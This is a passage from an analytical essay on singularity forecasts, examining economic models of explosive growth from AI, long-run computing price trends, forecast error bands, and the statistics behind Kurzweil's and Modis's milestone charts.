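| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, with freed inputs moved to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
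| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | 10,000 times |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They apply the same formula to shares of cost. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by half at σ = 0.5 and by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

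Those ceilings assume that workers and other inputs stay in their current tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu instead let the inputs that automation frees move to the remaining tasks, which gives the last column of the table. With 90% of tasks automated, each remaining task gets ten times the input, which raises the ceiling from tenfold to a hundredfold. The true ceiling is probably between the two, because a translator can retrain as an electrician within a few years, but an office block can't be used to mine copper.

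The two pairs of economists also disagree about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on published estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They point out that the published estimates include firms' decisions to hand tasks from people to machines when wages rise, and so overstate how well one task replaces another. Their reasoning is sound. If 90% of tasks become free and the other inputs are redeployed to the remaining tasks, output rises 27-fold at σ = 0.3 and 10,000-fold at σ = 0.75.

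Computers' share of income supports a value below 1. Jones and Tonetti find that this share of private business income fell from 4.3% at the height of the dot-com boom to about 3% in recent years, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

### How the last tasks change growth

Automating half the tasks can raise output only by a limited amount, but this does not cap growth if automation continues. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, output after t years is 1/(1 − 0.01t), the hyperbola of the first section. Its growth rate rises from 1% a year to 10% by year 90. Erdil and Besiroglu stress that when tasks are hard to substitute, automating the last ones is worth far more than automating the early ones, so steady automation leads to slow growth followed by very fast growth.

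If machines instead take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks every year, the remainder shrinks exponentially and output grows by a steady 1% a year. Jones and Tonetti's history of the US economy looks more like this. They estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over nearly 2% of the remaining tasks each year. They calculate that without any new automation after 1950, growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have been 87% lower. Machines kept improving, but most of the benefit came from using them for more tasks.

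The main weakness of this history is that Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. In their main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half the rate in ChatGPT's estimates, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then extend the model into the future, treating both research and production as sets of tasks that machines can take over. They set λ = 1 and φ = −2, so research alone could not cause explosive growth. Automation provides the rest of the feedback, because new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

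If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. In a talk in May 2026, Jones put growth in 2040 at 13%.

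In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on this work, Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by that date, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

The slow scenario is closer to an explosion than its growth figures suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually explodes if

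0.5% + x/(1−σ) > 3%

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5% is their assumption about how fast people improve at their own tasks, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. At σ = 0.3, x has to exceed 1.75%. Their estimate for private business is 1.7%, and for computers it is about 4%. At σ = 0.5 the threshold would drop to 1.25%, and a mere continuation of the past would also end in an explosion, though a distant one.

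Jones and Tonetti extrapolate future automation from its past rate. GATE, a model Epoch AI released in 2025, makes automation depend on computing power instead. Investment buys more computing, more computing lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. GATE therefore replaces the historical rate x with an assumption about how much computing each task requires, which is at least as hard to check.

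Other economists have used task models for shorter-term forecasts. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that raises it to 0.7. Both figures are far below explosive growth, but neither is an estimate for an economy in which machines can do every job.

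### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and rate each one as unlikely or very unlikely to block it. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all jobs, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. These ratings are judgements, since no growth model gives the probability of a new law or a shortage. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against adding the objections together as if independent, because several of them require a low σ and would all fail if it is high.

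**Regulation.** Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or limit the use of copyrighted data. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that AI is easier to regulate because it needs so much computing, but they argue that the economic and military rewards would be huge and that training keeps getting cheaper. They cite England's ban on exporting machinery and skilled workers, which smugglers defeated between the 1780s and the 1840s. This precedent shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about domestic rules. If a doctor has to approve every prescription, the approval remains a human task and becomes a weak link.

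**Physical inputs.** Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Erdil and Besiroglu see room for output to grow a hundredfold even without any gain in efficiency, because the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and buildings and cities cover less than 2% of habitable land. At 30% a year, that growth would take about 18 years.

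This reply shows how much the economy could grow, but not how fast. Erdil and Besiroglu's best precedent for rapid investment is China, whose economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its peak. They think AI could help to double that rate. They derive a 40% chance that a new bottleneck would stop growth from rising tenfold, based on how rarely new bottlenecks have appeared in history. They then lower this estimate because measured returns to scale are well above the 0.68 needed for an explosion, and because rapidly adding AI workers could produce explosive growth for some time anyway.

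Research also has weak links, such as slow experiments. A drug trial takes years no matter how quickly a machine designs the drug. If experiments account for half the cost of research, unlimited machine thinking at most doubles research effort at σ = 0.5. R then stops rising with A, and the feedback from technology to research stops. Benjamin Jones, whose recent work Jones and Tonetti cite, argues that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even if AI automates research and development.

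Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a broader version, in which some tasks are so much harder than others that automation takes generations. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. They think such a delay is implausible. The largest gap they consider plausible between AI's first visible effect on the economy and full automation is a factor of ten billion in training computation, which would take at most 30 to 40 years to cross. But that calculation assumes that computing is the obstacle, so it does not cover experiments that better computers would not speed up.

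**Human preferences.** Some people will always want a human teacher or therapist, just as they pay to watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that 5–10% of tasks are like this and that σ is about 0.7. Automating everything else would still multiply output by a thousand to ten thousand or more. If a quarter of tasks were like this and σ were 1/3, output would rise only eightfold. Over a decade, that would be growth of 23% a year, which is extremely fast but short of explosive.

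They apply the same arithmetic to AI that is too unreliable to work unsupervised, and concede that in that case growth could well stay below 30%. Safety failures could therefore slow the economy even without government intervention, because companies would protect themselves by keeping people in charge.

When a population doubles, output can double without anyone getting richer, because the number of consumers doubles too. Machine workers would add output but no consumers, so each person would have to consume more or better goods. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this makes explosive growth harder if AI does not speed up research, but argue that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents of their country would multiply output many times over without new inventions.

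Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life but did not change the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is good evidence that most other technologies, including fusion power, would not change it either. They make an exception for AI because only AI would turn labour into something that factories can produce. In his talk, Jones raises the possibility that the earlier inventions kept growth from slowing down, and that AI will only do the same for a while longer.

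### What economists can measure

Economists can estimate several of these conditions. They can estimate the returns to research in a field by comparing its progress with the effort that went into it, which shows whether automated research there could sustain itself. They can calculate the cost of a machine worker from chip prices and the amount of computation a job takes. As AI takes on real jobs, companies' computing bills can replace estimates of that amount based on guesses about the brain.

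Income shares give some indication of the balance between better machines and wider automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, cheaper machines lower capital's share of income and new uses for machines raise it. A lasting rise in computers' share would mean they are taking over work faster than their prices fall, the opposite of what has happened since 2000.

The rate of automation deserves the most attention because the estimate for private business is so close to the threshold. Surveys of how employees spend their time would give a better estimate than a chatbot's interpretation of industrial history.

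Nobody can yet measure whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow scenario in three versions. In the first, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the second, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth settles at 0.5% a year. In the third, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

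## Measured trends in computing, storage and communication

Kurzweil's argument begins with falling computer prices, and several of the economic models of an explosion also rely on them. Researchers have compiled records of those prices, and of progress in storage and communication, that in some cases go back to the nineteenth century. The gains were enormous, but the shape of the growth curve is disputed.

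### Six long records

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus used his own measures of processing speed and concluded that "there was a major break in the trend around World War II". *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) quotes this conclusion but analyses a wider data set that Koh and Magee published in 2006. That data set covers storage, communication and calculation, with one series for raw performance and one for performance per dollar in each category. The equipment ranges from punch cards to optical discs, from single cables to optical ones, and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

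Both teams kept only the machines that beat every earlier one, which spared them from tracking down every computer ever sold. But the values in such a list can only rise, so a period of stagnation appears only as a gap between entries.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant percentage growth rate. When Nagy and colleagues examined the deviations from those lines, they found that the trends were not straight and that the deviations were not independent of each other. They therefore fitted a more flexible curve, which can bend either way:

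y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here t is time, α and β set the level and the speed, and λ sets the shape. The curve solves dy/dt = β·y^(1−λ), which is the hyperbolic equation of the first section with −λ in place of B. Growth is exponential if λ is zero and hyperbolic if λ is negative. In the hyperbolic case, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. With λ = −0.05, for example, the doubling time gets about 0.035 years shorter each year, so a technology that now doubles every three years would reach infinity in 87 years.

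Nagy and colleagues found that λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin in all six series, so they could reject the plain exponential. They could not reject faster growth, but this is a weaker result than confirming it, because several faster curves fit about equally well. They also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and two exponentials joined at a breakpoint, and scored each curve on closeness of fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than it in four, but the scores were too close for a clear ranking. The estimated dates at which the hyperbola would reach infinity had error margins too wide to be useful.

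This partly supports Kurzweil's claim that growth rates rose over the long run. Nagy and colleagues, however, saw the same result as a reason to doubt that the trends are sustainable. If the hyperbola is right, progress has to change course before the date when the curve reaches infinity, whereas joined exponentials would mean that the trend has already changed once and could change again. Nagy and colleagues also warned that a curve fitted to past data may predict new data badly. This soon became relevant because the data set dates from 2006, when several hardware trends were already slowing.

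### Tuomi's dispute with Kurzweil

A few years earlier, Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), had complained that people applied Moore's law far beyond its original assumptions. Moore had written about the cheapest way to manufacture chips, but later writers applied his law to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Tuomi also disputed that computing had followed exponential trends at all.

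Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used could never have existed. One, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. The other, a recent purchase, cost $2,000 and ran a billion. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber quote this reply in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, and think the two men meant different things by "exponential". Tuomi used it in the strict sense of growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it very loosely. Kurzweil also supposed that Tuomi was claiming progress was linear, which Tuomi had never done.

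If the first of Kurzweil's two computers cost $3 million and he bought the second in about 2003, instructions per dollar rose six-million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 19 months on average. The comparison gives no evidence that the rate was steady, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two points.

The analysis by Nagy and colleagues supports Tuomi on the strict question, since a constant rate of growth does not fit any of the six series. However, it fails to fit because growth sped up, which does little to help critics of Kurzweil. The history of Moore's law gives them more support. Moore himself gave two doubling times, and an Intel executive, David House, gave a third of 18 months. Mollick (2006) remarks that the law's reputation as the one stable measure in a changing industry fits oddly with its actual performance. Because the law has been stated with three doubling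 times, growth can slow considerably before anyone says the law has failed.

### Where progress slowed

Muehlhauser and Rieber collected examples of trends that stopped or weakened. The clearest is clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, which stopped improving exponentially in 2004. A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book extends the old trend to 2016, based on a 2002 industry projection, but actual speeds fell far short of that projection.

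The number of transistors per chip continued to rise because manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip. This kept total computing power growing, but programs whose steps must run one after another benefit less.

Progress in memory and storage also slowed. For 20 years, makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled chip capacity every three years, or doubled it every 18 months. After 1998 a doubling took two years, and the one between 2006 and 2010 took four. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Hard-disk prices per gigabyte had been falling exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat, and some companies that had planned their services around ever cheaper storage struggled to keep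 their price promises.

In the same data, which end in the early 2010s, calculations per dollar were still growing exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber doubted that this growth could last, partly because of "dark silicon", the portion of a chip that has to stay switched off to prevent overheating.

More recent estimates differ widely. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of two and a half years implies a 256-fold gain over 20 years, while the sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's 2024 book implies a 33,000-fold gain. Part of the gap may come from the choice of machines. A series that moves from desktop processors to specialised AI chips will rise faster than one that follows a single type of chip. Both are legitimate measures, but the faster one reflects what a buyer can get for a particular kind of work, such as running neural networks, and overstates the gain for everything else.

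### Testing the 2001 formula

Kurzweil fitted his double exponential to twentieth-century machines, so later hardware provides a test on data he had not seen. The formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023.

The $60,000 chip in Erdil and Besiroglu's example performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 2.7 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula predicts about 400 times more per $1,000 for 2023, and it reaches the chip's level in late 2014. At the chip's price, the 10¹⁶ calculations per second that Kurzweil equates with one brain would have cost about $375,000 in 2023, compared with the $1,000 his formula predicts.

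Two adjustments would change the size of the shortfall, but neither would remove it. Excluding electricity from the $60,000 might halve the cost and reduce the shortfall to 200-fold. The second adjustment concerns the length of the numbers. Speed ratings for AI chips usually count operations on short, imprecise numbers, which neural networks tolerate. A chip handles fewer of the longer numbers used in ordinary scientific computing each second, so counting those instead, which would be more comparable with the old calculators and mainframes, would widen the shortfall.

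Even if Kurzweil had extended his curve from 2000 as a plain exponential, keeping its doubling time at that date of about 14 months, he would have predicted 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for 2023, about 50 times too high. The upward bend of his double exponential multiplied that error by almost eight.

Kurzweil's curve may also have been too high from the start. The $2,000 computer in his reply to Tuomi ran 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second per $1,000, and the formula gives about 30 times as much for 2003. Price-performance doubled every 15 months if measured from that computer to the 2023 chip, or every 21 months if measured from the curve's own value in 2000. The first figure probably overstates the growth, because it compares general instructions with the short-number operations of a specialised chip. Both are slower than the formula's average of about 12½ months for those years. Rapid exponential growth therefore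 continued after 2001, but without the acceleration that Kurzweil built into his formula.

This makes his dates more sensitive to his assumptions than they seemed on the original, steeper curve. Starting from the 2023 price, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2034 if price-performance doubles every sixteen months, and in about 2044 if it doubles every two and a half years. Each tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by another four to eight years.

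### How far ahead a trend can be projected

A forecast of this kind needs an error margin, but Kurzweil gave none. Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived one in *How predictable is technological progress?* and tested it on 53 technologies, including transistors and beer.

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year cost continues from its new, higher level and has no tendency to return to the old trend line. Forecasts from this model can be wrong because future shocks move the cost away from its expected path, and because a few decades of data give only a rough estimate of the drift.

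To check the model, Farmer and Lafond pretended to stand at some date in the past, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this 6,391 times. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted, provided they assumed that a shock in one year partly carries over into the next. They measured this carry-over with a parameter θ and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors best. The variance of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes with a typical shock of size K, is then

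K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m−1)/m)·(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

The τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term from the uncertain drift.

Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of data for transistors, so m is 37. The drift is −0.50 a year and K is 0.24. Over 20 years the logarithm of the cost should fall by 10, so the cost should fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The formula gives a variance of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 1.81. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 3.55, each way. Since e^3.55 is about 35, the forecast is a fall by a factor of between 630 and 770,000. Even if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly, the band would still extend by a factor of 18 each way.

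The same calculation for other technologies in their data gives the following results.

| Technology | Years of data | Halving time of cost | Central forecast after 20 years | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 1.4 years | 22,000 times cheaper | 630 to 770,000 times cheaper |
| DRAM | 37 | 1.5 years | 8,100 times cheaper | 29 to 2.3 million times cheaper |
| Solar panels | 34 | 6.9 years | 7.4 times cheaper | 1.3 times dearer to 71 times cheaper |
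| Milk (US) | 79 | 35 years | 1.5 times cheaper | 1.1 to 2 times cheaper |

The wide price bands for computing are narrower when expressed in time. A factor of 35 is about seven years of progress at the transistor's average pace, so someone who forecast in year 0 that transistors would reach a certain price in year 20 could expect to be right to within about seven years. At 22 years, the band for transistors is a factor of about 44, so a 400-fold error over that period is far too large to attribute to chance.

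Several features of the test make the bands somewhat optimistic. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. They also found signs that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though they had few long series to judge by. They noted that, because growth was faster in the very long records, a constant rate is a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

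Many ordinary products, such as milk, get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, which is also an exponential trend. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil attributes exponential growth to every aspect of information technology, as if this set it apart. Computing differs from ordinary products in its rate of improvement, which can change.

### Does progress follow time or production?

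Moore's law treats progress as a matter of time, as though costs would fall whatever anyone did. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule after studying aircraft. In Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = B·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is a constant, and w measures how fast cost falls. Each doubling of x reduces cost by the same percentage, usually because people learn by making things.

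*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two laws and several alternatives on 62 technologies, using forecasts from past dates much as Farmer and Lafond did. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls at the constant rate w·g, which is Moore's law.

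The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every year, and each doubling cuts cost by 30%. If this continues for ten years, cost falls to about 3% of its present level under both laws. If annual production instead stays at the latest year's level, cumulative production rises only sixfold in ten years. Cost then falls to about 40% of its present level under Wright's law, but still to about 3% under Moore's law.

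Production can grow without higher spending, because the same money buys more as prices fall. If buyers spend a fixed sum every year, Wright's law implies that cumulative production, x, grows at a rate proportional to x^w. This is the equation from the first section with B = w − 1. Fixed spending therefore supports exponential progress only if each doubling of production at least halves the cost. If cost falls by 30% per doubling, w is about 0.5, and progress slows unless spending rises each year. Kurzweil assumed rising spending on computers when he derived his equations, and under Wright's law even exponential progress may require it.

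Economists do not agree that Wright's law describes a real cause. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, list several doubts. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs may drive production rather than the other way round. Some researchers found large improvements in technologies that companies had hardly begun to produce. Others found fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Lafond and colleagues show that past data can separate the two laws well only if production growth fluctuates a lot, and production of the 51 products they studied mostly followed a smooth trend. The historical record therefore gives little guidance on what would happen if the market for chips stopped expanding, which is the case that matters most for a long projection.

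### Modis and the S-curve

An exponential trend turns into an S-curve if production levels off or a technology nears its limits. Kurzweil expects the final limit for computing to matter only after the Singularity. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that this limit is much closer.

Modis estimates how much growth remains after Kurzweil's "knee". He recognises that an exponential has no knee, but suggests that the word could mean the moment when a process that looks exponential starts to have a serious effect on society. He then tries to locate this moment on an S-curve. When the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it. Modis argues that nobody could confuse the two curves by then, so the knee must come no later than this point, with at least a sevenfold increase remaining.

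To set the earliest possible date, Modis compares growth to a tree seedling, which rabbits can still destroy until it reaches about a tenth of its final height. He thinks no process that small can seriously affect society, and supports this with historical cases. When cars had replaced horses in the United States in the early 1930s, cumulative American oil production was about 7% of its fitted ceiling, which left room for a 14-fold increase. He concludes that growth after the knee is roughly a factor of ten, far too little for a Singularity.

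The lower limit in this calculation is better supported than the upper one. The 15% figure follows from the formula for the S-curve, but it is only a minimum. If a trend has not yet begun to bend, its ceiling may be seven times higher or seven million times higher. The upper limit rests only on the seedling rule, which has no mathematical basis, and computing is a strong counterexample. Computers already had a serious effect on society in 2003, and the comparison between Kurzweil's $2,000 machine and the chip of 2023 suggests a further gain of about 50,000-fold. Even if the mismatch between the two kinds of machine inflated that figure a hundredfold, the gain would still be 500-fold.

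Some of Modis's other forecasts can be checked more directly. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise at most eightfold from its level in about 2012. By his account, the number had doubled every two years since the early 1970s. That is about a million-fold rise by 2012, so his ceiling would be about eight million times the starting level. Jones's hundred-million-fold rise in the transistors on people's desks is about 12 times that ceiling, but the comparison is loose because he counts everything on the desk. Modis also predicted that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would reach a temporary ceiling at 33% of the population within ten years. By 2022, well over half of that population was online.

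S-curves have worked better elsewhere. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and predicted that they would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the late 1990s, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. Later data matched his prediction. The method is most useful once a curve has visibly begun to bend, as Modis's work on world population shows. A fit to the figures since the time of Christ gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, more than a hundred times the ceiling from his fit to the twentieth century. He cites a simulation study which found that the uncertainty in such a ceiling can reach 75% either way, but the gap between his two fits is far larger because the choice of period affects the result more than noise in the data does.

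Kurzweil replies that a new paradigm takes over, but Modis answers that the successive S-curves fit inside a larger S-curve, the envelope, which also flattens. In his scheme, each generation of a technology lasts longer than the one before until the envelope is half complete, and then the generations get shorter. He applied this to the Windows operating system. Windows XP had lasted longest and the next two versions only a little over half as long, so he judged the technology to be 70–80% exhausted and expected its growth to end by the late 2020s.

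Kurzweil interprets ever shorter generations as a sign of acceleration, while Modis interprets them as a sign of exhaustion. Deciding between these views requires looking at how much each generation improves on the last. In computing, the evidence since 2004 partly supports Kurzweil. When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers turned to many processors working in parallel, and price-performance kept improving. But only some kinds of program benefit from this shift, and its success does not guarantee that the next one will succeed.

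### Limits of money and physics

The first limit chip makers reach will probably be financial. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson, who wrote in 2004 that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. At that pace it rises a hundredfold in 20 years, while a world economy growing 3% a year less than doubles. Companies can pay for this for some time by selling many more chips from fewer factories, but not indefinitely, and the financial pressure begins long before any component shrinks to the size of an atom.

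Physics also limits the energy efficiency of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A chip that performs 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws a kilowatt uses about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 200 million times the minimum for a single bit. But each operation in an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases around 2,000, efficiency can improve by a factor of about 100,000, or 17 doublings. Starting from 2023, those doublings would take until about 2045 at one every sixteen months, or until about 2065 at one every two and a half years.

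This arithmetic is rough, but it places the limit for conventional chips within the period of Kurzweil's forecast. Growth could continue for the couple of centuries he allowed before such limits take effect only with a different kind of machine. Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information, so a machine that ran every step reversibly could in principle avoid it. Quantum mechanics would still cap that machine's speed, since it limits how fast any physical system can change state, but the cap is too remote to matter this century. Nobody has yet built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips, so for now it belongs with the paradigms that Solomonoff said we can only take on faith.

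## Lists of historical milestones

Kurzweil argues that the trend in computing is the latest stage of an acceleration that began with the first living cells about four billion years ago. His evidence is a group of charts in *The Singularity Is Near*, the best known of which is "Countdown to Singularity". But people chose the events on these charts, and their choices may explain much of the acceleration they show.

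### How the chart works

Each point marks a milestone such as the first multicellular life, the invention of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the milestone occurred, and its vertical position shows how many years passed before the next one on the list, both on logarithmic scales. The first cells are in one corner, two billion years before the next milestone, and the transistor is near the opposite corner, a few decades before the next. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

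The slope of the line is about one, so the gap between an event and the next is a fixed fraction of the first event's age, roughly half. On the list behind one of the charts, the first cells with nuclei date from two billion years ago and the next event from one billion. Writing dates from about 4,900 years ago, and the next event, Greek democracy, from about 2,400.

Kurzweil presented the data as evidence from 15 independent sources. Modis replied in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that all of it came from two of his own articles, for which he had collected 14 lists. He had supplied the dates for one list, another consisted of his own guesses, and the other twelve had heavily influenced those two lists. One of the twelve was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth source was the average of 13 of the others.

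### A measure of complexity

The first of those articles, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), combines 302 dates from 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History. Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that get logarithmically longer towards the past, choosing them so that each held one cluster of dates. He used the peaks of these clusters as his 28 milestones.

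He wanted to know how fast complexity had grown, but found no usable measure of it. He therefore defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, then

complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

This formula calculates complexity from dates, without any information about cells, brains or machines. It also implies, oddly, that the milestone of about 1950 (the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) added some 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life.

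Modis then fitted two curves, measuring time by milestone number instead of date. One was an exponential, on which each gap between milestones is about 0.47 times the one before. The next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. Because these gaps have a finite sum, an exponential in milestone number is a hyperbola in calendar time, and all future milestones would arrive within about 25 years. Modis considered this absurd, since people then in middle age would live to see all the change that could ever happen.

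He preferred an S-curve, arguing that complexity grows like a population competing for a limited resource, because a system with too many connections adapts badly. On his curve, complexity grew fastest around 1990, and the next three gaps between milestones would be 38, 45 and 69 years. Since an S-curve is symmetrical, he also concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life, but 27 gaps are weak evidence for that conclusion.

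The S-curve fitted somewhat better. If it were the true curve, errors at least as large as those observed would occur about 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the exponential. Neither figure is low enough to reject either curve. The curves differ mainly for recent milestones, where Modis relied on his own list for the twentieth century and had to assume the size of the errors. By 2006 he was writing that the uncertainties were too great to take these fits seriously.

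Later events have not settled whether the exponential or the S-curve fits better. In an update written with twenty more years of data, Modis noted that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared, while the S-curve predicted the next one around 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next around 2050–2052. AI therefore arrived after the dates predicted by the exponential but before the date predicted by the S-curve. Someone who favoured the exponential could nominate the smartphone for 2008 and deep learning for 2015, because the method has no rule that would exclude them.

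### The hyperbola in the lists

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the number of milestones per year, which is 1 divided by the gap. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, applied this method to both lists and fitted the equation

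rate = C / (t* − t)^β

Here t is the date, t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite, and C and β are constants.

| List | C | β | Singular date t* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 27 milestones | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov, 20 milestones | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the rate that the curve accounts for, so both fits are nearly perfect. With β equal to 1, the equation is the hyperbola from the first section with B = 1. It gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and one per hundred years around 1829. In Korotayev's equation, the rate takes 100 years to double from 1829 and only about 14 from 2001, whereas the exponential acceleration Kurzweil describes would have a constant doubling time.

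Korotayev distrusted such lists because he disagreed with many of the events and dates. He changed his mind when the curves for Modis's and Panov's lists turned out almost identical, even though the two men had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date on both lists. For much of the time between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans, the lists hardly correspond.

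Korotayev nevertheless does not expect an explosion in the late 2020s. World population followed the same kind of curve, with almost the same singular date, and began to diverge from it in the early 1970s. He therefore interprets the date as a sign of a turning point after which change slows, and thinks the slowdown began decades ago. Panov had calculated a singular date of 2004, and later studied the slowing of scientific and technical growth.

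Like any hyperbola, the equation cannot be used to predict what happens after it fails, so it does not support this interpretation over Kurzweil's. Korotayev bases his case for a slowdown on population and economic data. More recently, *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world stands on the threshold of the era of technological singularity"; Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev, 2025) also links the late 2020s to AI. It discusses the chance of human-level AI by 2027–2029 and a fundamental change in how humanity evolves.

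### A list that accelerates by itself

This pattern can arise easily. Suppose one important event has happened every ten years for more than 10,000 years. A chronicler cannot list them all, so she includes more of the recent ones, which are better recorded and interest readers more. Her list has the events of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years ago, and so on back to 10,240, each twice as long ago as the one before.

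| Listed event | Years to next listed event | Events left out in between | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 years ago | 5,120 | 511 | one per 10 years |
| 1,280 years ago | 640 | 63 | one per 10 years |
| 160 years ago | 80 | 7 | one per 10 years |
| 20 years ago | 10 | 0 | one per 10 years |

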